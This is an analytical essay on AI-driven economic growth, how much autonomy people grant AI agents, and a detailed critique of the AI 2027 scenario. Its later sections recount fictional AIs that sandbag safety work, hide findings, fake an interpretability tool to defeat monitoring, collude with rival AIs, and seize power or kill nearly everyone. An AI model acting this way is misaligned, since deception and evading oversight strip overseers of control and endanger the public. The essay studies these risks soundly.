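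As makers gained experience, robots would get cheaper and the doubling time would shrink, perhaps to days or weeks. Davidson and Hadshar, who call their paper a rough research note, point out that rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. This is thin evidence, since robots, unlike animals, would need copper mines and power stations to multiply.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, reached a similar starting speed from better data in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). Binder applied John von Neumann's method for finding an economy's fastest possible growth rate to the US government's record of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. With free labour and no new technology, output would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. If the economy reinvested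 only half its output and people consumed the rest, output would double every 20 months.

But Binder doesn't expect this speed at the beginning, because the factories that build robots don't exist yet. In his model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and two more to double again, while robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions a year within a few years. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* estimates that about 16,000 humanoid robots were produced in 2025. The precision gearing in the joints currently limits production to roughly 500,000 a year, although Epoch AI expects that limit to rise.

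In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who can refuse an instruction, so no machine has to act alone. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If its whole economy grew tenfold while everyone else's stood still, its share would rise to 77% before robots had replaced any workers. But the AI would be instructing millions of workers in real time, so nobody could review the instructions first, and many of the managers and engineers who now understand the factories would have moved to the shop floor. Workers can see when an instruction is dangerous to them, but they don't always know what the part they are making is for.

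### How a lead could grow by itself

A fast-growing economy doesn't pull away from others that grow equally fast. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) therefore relies on a stronger assumption, that after AI automates work, bigger economies will grow faster than smaller ones. In its simplest model, output at time t is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is the same for everyone. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output. An economy twice the size of another grows at twice the percentage rate, which makes it bigger still.

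Suppose the world splits into two blocs that neither trade nor copy each other. The formula gives the growth the leader needs to reach 99% of world output:

| Leader's share at the start | Leader's growth by the time it has 99% | Everyone else's growth by then |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 60% | 196-fold | 3-fold |
| 51% | 2,400-fold | 25-fold |

A country with a bare majority of the world economy would eventually dominate, but only after enormous growth. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the world's energy use could grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold before the Earth runs out of room, so a country that started at 51% might come close to that limit before it dominated. Forethought suggests that a country could instead seize most of the energy available in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's output reaches the Earth. It leaves open whether a country with 60% of the economy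 could seize much more than 60% of that energy.

A leader with less than half of world output would fall behind, because the others could trade with one another and grow faster as a bloc. Forethought thinks the United States might get past half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If American output grew eight times as much as everyone else's, the American share would rise from about 25% to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

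The leader would then have to stop trading on ordinary terms, which would hurt its economy, partly because no country can make advanced chips alone. Forethought imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts everyone's output to a third. If its output then doubled every year, the leader would recover in about 19 months, so it might accept the loss.

Copying is a more serious problem. Followers can adopt a technology without paying to discover it, which is how Japan and later China caught up quickly. AI might strengthen this effect, because most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI companies would make the most money by, for example, telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots, and the robots they built, would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to ban these companies from making their most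 profitable sales. Forethought concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop copying. It thinks the leaders most likely to manage this are an American-led alliance that extends today's controls on chip exports, or a small group that has taken over a government.

The leader in AI also might not lead in industry. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill, discusses the possibility that an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance.

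Binder's figures support a more modest advantage. In his model the economy's doubling time stays constant as it grows, so a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much as its rival and keeps that ratio. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates, the United States produced two to three times as much as the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, but it couldn't dominate it. Producing four times as much would help greatly in a long conventional war, but the weaker side would still have its nuclear missiles.

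A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects copying the leader's technology to get harder once AIs do the research. No human would know the important secrets, so nobody could leak them, and a foreign government couldn't place a spy among AIs in a data centre. This is plausible, but the same secrecy would mean that none of the leader's own citizens knew how its technology worked, and the country would have to rely on output its people couldn't check.

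A company would have even less room for caution. Forethought considers a firm trying to outgrow the rest of the world with a monopoly on the best AI, $1 trillion of physical capital and nine months before a competitor catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the firm's capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Forethought thought this unlikely, though later work made it less sure. A firm that had to grow this fast couldn't wait even a week for an approval.

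### Many services or one agent

A country could put AI in every factory without putting any one AI in charge of them. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) calls this kind of arrangement comprehensive AI services. He argues that a large collection of systems, each doing a limited job, can help people with every task.

His example is medical research. A single superintelligence ordered to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people to experiment on. But the research can be divided into many tasks. One system could develop laboratory techniques, others could run experiments or compare proposals, and people would decide on funding, human trials and treatments. No system would be given the job of curing cancer by whatever means worked.

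Drexler accepts that the need for speed will push people to hand over some decisions, such as steering missiles or trading shares. He thinks this pressure doesn't extend to strategy, where quality matters more than speed: "If AI systems can make excellent decisions, then they can suggest excellent options." People can choose among the options, and a strategy they choose slowly can still provide for a very fast response, as American nuclear planning does.

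Applied to growth, this would mean granting the permissions in small pieces. A system could run a steel mill without seeking approval, but it couldn't buy another mill. Taking over would require thousands of such systems to cooperate. Drexler thinks collusion among diverse systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. But AI companies sell the same few general models for thousands of jobs, so the systems in the mills might be nearly identical. Drexler also concedes that anyone with access to the full range of services could use them to build a general agent.

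Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argues against such restraint in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He was responding to Bostrom's idea of oracles and to an earlier proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who wanted advanced AI to work like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. Branwen says people want to be at their destination rather than get good advice about the route.

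His economic argument applies Amdahl's law to trading. The faster a program gets, the more its human overseer holds it back. The overseer may also stop being useful. In chess matches between people assisted by programs, the people at first helped a lot by choosing among the programs' suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided the games.

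He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than AIs that only answer questions. An agent can always choose only to answer questions, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best adviser. It may do better, because it can choose which data to study or which experiment to run next. This is probably true, but many of the actions he lists happen inside the computer, such as concentrating on one part of an image. A developer can allow those without giving the AI control of a bank account.

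On the economic argument, Branwen and Drexler agree about trading and missiles but differ over how many other decisions will become like those. That depends heavily on how fast the economy grows. Suppose a government takes six months to approve each round of new factories. If the economy would otherwise double once a year, the first delay leaves it with about 30% less output than it could have had. If it would double every six weeks, as rat populations can, the delay leaves it with a twentieth of its potential output. In Binder's economy, people could keep making the strategic decisions Drexler wants them to make and still have fast growth. In the later stages that Davidson and Hadshar imagine, they probably couldn't do both, at least if a rival had stopped requiring approval.

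### How much freedom users grant

Programmers have already had to choose, on a small scale, how much freedom to give an AI. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined millions of interactions with the company's models, including those through Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission by default before each action that could change something, but users could switch to approving everything automatically.

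New users did this in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did it in over 40%. The experienced users still paid attention, interrupting the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from the user's instruction until the agent stops.) The median turn took only 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand went from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. These turn lengths didn't jump when Anthropic released new models, so users seem to have been letting the agent do more of what it could already do.

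Anthropic also looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. People appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these judgments and sometimes mistakenly detected human involvement, so 73% is an upper limit. People took part in 87% of the actions in very simple tasks but only 67% in complex ones. They therefore checked less often where mistakes would be harder to spot, though complex tasks also have far more steps.

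In August Anthropic went further and changed the default. Mboizi (2026), in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users*, reported that from 14 August most subscribers would get a mode that drops routine permission requests and relies on automatic security checks. One reason, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, was that users already approved 97% of requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless.

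In a more telling test, described on the software blog Hyrax, human reviewers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic checker caught 937 (89%). The reviewers blocked about 17% early in a session but only 5% after more than 50 requests. Hyrax was reporting Anthropic's data second-hand, and Anthropic benefits if customers let its agents run longer. It says that teams using the new mode complete about 25% more code changes.

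If the figures are right, a programmer who insists on approving everything works more slowly and is less protected against ordinary mistakes. This strengthens Branwen's case. But the company that made the agent also supplies the automatic checker, and a user can't easily tell how well it would work against an agent trying to get past it.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Firms have granted this kind of freedom before, knowing that it could go badly. Knight Capital, one of the biggest traders of American shares, started using new trading software on 1 August 2012, but a technician had failed to install it on one of the firm's eight servers. This accidentally activated an obsolete program on that server, which began buying and selling without limit. In about 45 minutes, Knight made four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost about $440 million.

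American regulators already required brokers to have controls that would block runaway orders, and the Securities and Exchange Commission later found Knight's inadequate. Before the market opened, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the fault, but nobody acted on them. When staff did react, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, and the old program started running on those as well. Branwen finds the disaster unsurprising, because no high-speed trading firm could stay profitable with many people in the process.

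Other institutions contained the damage, and the rest of the market hardly suffered. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled the trades in six stocks. Goldman Sachs bought the shares Knight didn't want, and a group of investors put in $400 million within a week. Regulators fined Knight $12 million in 2013, the year it merged with Getco, a competitor.

This worked because Knight was small compared with the institutions around it, and because the program had no goal of keeping itself running. A company or country that had outgrown the rest of the world would have no larger institution to turn to, as Knight had Goldman Sachs. If the same AI also ran the exchange and the other banks, its mistakes might appear in all of them at once.

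### How slowly firms adopt AI

Outside software and trading, AI is spreading much more slowly. The share of American firms that said they use it, in response to the same Census Bureau question, rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026). At that pace, half of all firms would not be using AI for more than four years. Firms also count as users long before they let an AI run anything.

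Even where people use AI heavily, output grows less than activity. In a study MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. Somebody still has to decide what is worth releasing, and customers have to want it.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI gains power over the world mainly as people put it to use, and that organisations, laws and habits limit how fast people can do so. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the whole building around them. On this view, society has time to learn from accidents and tighten its controls before anything decisive happens.

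Binder replies that slow adoption only delays an industrial explosion. He argues that an AI that could do any job would arrive more like a skilled worker than like electricity, because it could work in existing buildings. The Census figures can't settle this, because no firm has yet been able to buy the AI he assumes. He also thinks that if one government held back, another would not. He considers a delay of a few years trivial because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

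For a developer trying to use a lead, though, those few years are a long time. On Binder's own path, electricity doubles after four years and again after six, so a rival that starts two years later has half as much as the leader in the sixth year. The four-to-one advantage appears only when both economies are doubling every year. Until then, the leader has to stop the rival from copying or stealing its AI. In the hacking contest between Anthropic and OpenAI, the lead lasted a few months. Slow adoption therefore makes a decisive advantage harder to get, although it also makes an AI easier to control.

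### Losing influence without a takeover

Narayanan and Kapoor's slow path has its own danger. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their influence without any AI seizing power. Economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part in cultural life. As AI replaces people in these roles, they lose that leverage. This could happen even if each replacement is sensible and every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

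Binder describes how full automation could let every government ignore its people, as rulers who live off oil revenue already can. Citizens might lose control of their government even if it beat all its rivals and kept perfect control of its AI.

The citizens might not notice a moment to object. They might even grow richer. Binder thinks an automated economy could give everyone the living standards of a wealthy American within about a decade. They could still vote, and a state could pass laws giving them a share of the machines. But a state competing with another has a reason to give them less. Suppose the leader starts two years ahead and reinvests half its output, which then doubles every 20 months. If its rival reinvests everything and doubles its output every 12 months, the rival catches up in five years.

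## The two endings of AI 2027

A race gives a state reasons to relax its control over its AI in the laboratory, the army and the factory, and each decision can look sensible at the time. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story in which one developer makes all of these decisions in little more than a year. In one ending the AI kills nearly everybody, and in the other the AI gives a small group of Americans control of the world.

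AI 2027 is fiction built on forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his four co-authors extrapolated trends in computing power and test scores, ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. They trusted their forecast through the end of 2026 more than the rest, because after that the AI in the story speeds up its own development. They thought progress in 2027 could be up to five times faster or slower than they described. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were later. One of them, Eli Lifland, acknowledged in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vaguer claims are more likely to come true, but he thinks specific ones are worth having even if they are unlikely. The story's specific claims are useful for judging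 the four-step argument, because Kokotajlo and his co-authors had to decide who would give the AI each permission and why.

### Up to the vote

The developer is a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Its main rival is DeepCent, a Chinese company that has absorbed most of its country's AI research and benefits from a model that Chinese spies stole from OpenBrain. OpenBrain keeps its best models in-house and uses them to help build their successors. In March 2027 it creates Agent-3, which reasons in long lists of numbers instead of English. This works better, but nobody can read the numbers. People need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work.

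By September OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which think about fifty times as fast as people and make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 also guards the company's network, because it is a superb hacker and OpenBrain fears Chinese spies. Agent-4 therefore already has all four permissions within OpenBrain.

Agent-4 doesn't want what OpenBrain wants. Its training rewarded success on every task but rewarded honesty only where the trainers could check it. It ends up wanting to continue its research and gain influence, and it secretly plans to make its successor loyal to itself. The safety team finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 makes it better at some safety research, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. Tools that look for suspicious thoughts also raise alarms, but they are prone to false alarms. Someone leaks the team's memo to the *New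 York Times*, and government officials join company leaders on an Oversight Committee. With DeepCent two months behind, the Committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The two endings differ because two of its ten members vote differently.

### The race ending

In this ending the Committee votes 6–4 to go on using Agent-4, after some quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear. The AI's freedom then grows in steps:

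| When | What the AI may do | Who allows it, and why | Could people take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Agent-4 goes on with its research, including the design of Agent-5 | The Committee, because the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is close | Yes, by going back to Agent-3 |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 works on power plants, products, lobbying, weapons research and cyberattacks | OpenBrain and the Committee, to beat China | Yes |
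| December 2027 | Agent-5 advises senior politicians, officials and officers | The administration, because the advice is excellent | Probably, if they tried |
| First half of 2028 | Agent-5 controls OpenBrain's computing power and serves the public | OpenBrain and officials, who almost always accept its recommendations | Only on paper, since it has subverted the monitoring |
| Later in 2028 | Agent-5 runs weapons without people in the loop and directs new industrial zones | The military and the government, because Agent-5 warns of terrifying Chinese weapons | No |
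| 2029 | A joint successor, Consensus-1, replaces the American and Chinese AIs | Both governments, to end the arms race | No |

Kokotajlo and colleagues call December 2027 "probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance" of controlling their future. This is surprisingly early, because Agent-5 doesn't command a robot army yet. People could probably still shut it down if it tried to seize power, so it waits. But in December people lose the will to stop it. Cabinet members and generals talk to Agent-5 for hours a day, and losing it would feel to them like losing a laptop and a best friend at once.

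The date of the last chance to shut down Agent-5 therefore depends on how persuasive it is. If officials kept their distance from it, they might still shut it down in early 2028, and the last chance would come when the army started to rely on it. Someone who doubts that an AI could charm a whole government would put this date some months later, but the extra time helps only if somebody uses it to look for a problem.

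The monitoring fails partly because Agent-5 is cheaper to run than Agent-3 or Agent-4. OpenBrain finds it hard to justify paying more for a stupider AI, so it leaves most of the monitoring to the obsolete Agent-2. Agent-5 also supplies a fake tool for reading AIs' thoughts. The tool gives the right result in every test case, then reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless. An oracle that told the truth only when it expected a check would pass its tests in the same way.

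OpenBrain and its government don't even get the advantage they took these risks for. In November 2027 Agent-5 offers them the prospect of a decisive victory over China, but by 2029 both countries have enormous arsenals and settle for a treaty. The two countries' AIs, which don't want to fight each other, have proposed the treaty's centrepiece, a new AI called Consensus-1. Each government believes Consensus-1 will serve both countries, but it serves the AIs that designed it. In 2030 it gets permission to build where people live, and in the middle of that year it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

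### The slowdown ending

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the other ending afterwards and, according to a footnote in AI 2027, found it harder because they were trying to reach a good outcome from a difficult starting point. In this ending, the Committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies communicate, so they have to message one another in English, which weaker models can read. It also brings in several dozen outside experts, who isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and ask each one the same questions about its research. Their answers contradict one another. OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read an AI's mind and has been hiding this, and shuts it down.

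OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which has to think in English. Safer-1 still has bad goals, but people can read its thoughts, so it can't plot much without their noticing. Thinking in English makes it slower. It speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, so a month's work yields less than two years of progress instead of nearly six. Researchers try out many training methods and read the resulting models' thoughts to see which goals each method produced. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, whose thoughts they can read and which has the goals they intended. AI 2027 acknowledges in a footnote that OpenBrain has Agent-4 help train Safer-1, because people would be too slow on their own.

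All this uses up OpenBrain's lead. The President restores it with the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry. He shuts down the projects of the five next-best American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. OpenBrain then has half the world's supply, five times DeepCent's share. Few real companies could count on the government to do this for them.

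After this the caution fades. People can't read Safer-3's thoughts, so they rely on Safer-2 to do it. The President asks Safer-3 for strategic options and chooses one called "We win, they lose" over a deal with China. Both countries start building robots and weapons. In April OpenBrain has Safer-4, far cleverer than any human in every field. AIs wrote most of its tests and most of the case that it is safe, and the researchers know that if Safer-4 has the wrong goals, they won't find out until it is too late. Some beg for more time. But DeepCent's AI was already doing research at 150 times the normal pace in February, so waiting a month would give DeepCent more than twelve years of progress at the normal pace.

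Safer-4 turns out to be trustworthy. When DeepCent's new AI secretly offers to betray China, Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House. The AIs negotiate a treaty, and the United States and China begin replacing their chips with ones that can run only a jointly designed AI. In 2030 a bloodless coup, which the AIs have planned for years, brings down the Chinese government, and countries join a world government under American control. This gives the Oversight Committee a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. The committee has ten to twenty members from government and the technology companies, including the President.

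### Control or trust

From October 2027 to January 2028, OpenBrain comes fairly close to tight control. It has shut down the AI it distrusted, and it can read the replacement's thoughts and stop it. But it uses these months only for research. The robots, the weapons and the negotiations that defeat China all come later, when Safer-4 has the same four permissions that Agent-5 has in the other ending. Nobody tries to beat China with Safer-2, whose thoughts people can still read, so the story doesn't show whether a developer could win without giving up control.

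The good ending therefore depends on the AI being and remaining trustworthy. The jointly designed AI must put the treaty above any later order or attempt to retrain it, so people permanently give up the power to correct it. Safer-4's conduct is also a little worrying. It tells DeepCent's AI that its American masters are not yet ambitious enough to realise their destiny, which means it already has opinions about what they should want.

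People's trust in Safer-4 comes from a chain in which each AI checks the next. If each handover had a 95% chance of going well, independently of the others, a chain of ten would succeed about 60% of the time. Later handovers might go better, because later AIs should be better at checking, but one early mistake could make every later check unreliable.

Even if the AI is trustworthy, the question of who controls the Committee remains open. Its members can read all of one another's conversations with the AI, which makes plotting harder. In a box, AI 2027 calls it plausible that the members eventually hand their power to Congress, and also plausible that they keep it for good. If the members stayed united, Congress could do little, because the Committee's AIs would be running much of the government and the army.

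### The pace so far

The obvious objection to AI 2027 is that everything happens too fast. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) forecasts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They reported that measurable quantities had progressed at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and that most of their qualitative predictions were on pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion they predicted. The best score on a standard programming test was 74.5%, below the 85% they had predicted for mid-2025. AI was also speeding up research less than they had predicted, partly because they had overestimated how much it was helping at the start.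 They made that estimate before seeing METR's trial, in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools.

The 65% figure depends on how the authors average their predictions. If every prediction counts equally, the median is 84%, but seven of the fifteen are about computing power, and they trust the lower figure more. At 65% of the pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence, which takes up 2027 in the story, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

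Some of the gap may have closed since then. In a later reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that revenue was further ahead of the prediction. In the story, AI speeds up software research 1.9 times by the end of 2026. METR's October estimate for Anthropic was also 1.9 times, but it compared the company with its own past, not with a world without AI.

Slower progress would give a real Oversight Committee more time. In the story, seven months pass between the first AI that can out-program everyone and the vote. At 65% of that pace, nearly eleven months would pass. But AI Futures Project found that the leading American companies were within two months of one another, while OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead. A company with a lead of two months or less would have trouble spending one of them on a weaker model. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*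 (2026), which AI Futures Project published a month before the grading, is a variant in which two American rivals are one month behind OpenBrain. It also drops the assumption that OpenBrain simply shuts Agent-4 down.

These grades cover speed and money better than the AIs' goals. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong.

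### Factories and governments

In AI 2027, robot production grows very quickly, reaching a million a month by the middle of 2028. America makes about a million cars a month, so AI 2027 estimates that converting a tenth of the country's car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. It admits that nobody has converted factories that fast before, but argues that superintelligences would talk every worker through every step while chasing every supplier by phone. It also cites, "with a massive grain of salt", a claim by the head of Nvidia that Elon Musk built a huge data centre in about a tenth of the usual time.

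The comparison with Musk's builders is weak, because they were installing chips that somebody else had already made. A million robots a month is 24 times the number of humanoids that Epoch AI thinks today's supply of precision gearing would allow, although AI 2027 also counts vehicles and factory machines. Slower factories would give people longer to use their weapons and off switches, but they wouldn't change the story's turning point, which comes before most of the robots exist.

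Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raised a different objection in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), arguing that the leading AI in the story becomes almost godlike while everybody else's defences stay roughly where they were. He argued that a world that can cure most diseases should also be much better at detecting and blocking a plague, and that people with their own AIs should be harder to manipulate. This is a good criticism of how easily Consensus-1 wins. But in the story, DeepCent's powerful AI sees through Agent-5 and makes a deal with it instead of warning anyone, so having more AIs helps only if some of them are on people's side.

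In 2026, governments were more careful about what they handed over to AI than the officials in the story. India's cyber agency kept its sensitive data away from Mythos, and the American government suspended access to Mythos 5. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models even though rivals were close behind. However, American military doctrine now accepts that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, which is nearly the argument that persuades the generals in the story.

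AI 2027 answers doubts of this kind by saying that predicting an AI smarter than any human is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It gives a concrete story instead of a vague claim that the AI would find some way to win, and it invites critics to write their own scenarios. That is fair, but the handover still depends on a skill that nobody has observed. The AIs that Hackenburg and colleagues tested could shift people's opinions in a short conversation, but Agent-5 would have to keep a government's trust through every decision in the table.

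### What the authors want instead

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't recommend either ending. They think voting to slow down was right, but they call the rest of that ending muddling through, with luck and optimistic assumptions about alignment. In July 2026 the same team called for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, wanted development to take perhaps a decade instead of one year. In their new scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, the two countries ban runaway self-improvement. According to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to a podcast about it, superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after years of work on alignment and on spreading power widely, and people can reverse course throughout.

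Under this plan no country would race to a decisive advantage, so none would have to free an AI to use such an advantage. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese diplomats discuss a version of this idea in December 2027, either pausing AI development or regulating it jointly. Engineers on both sides think they could enforce an agreement, but neither government wants to be seen giving in, and neither is convinced the other would keep its word, so they do nothing.
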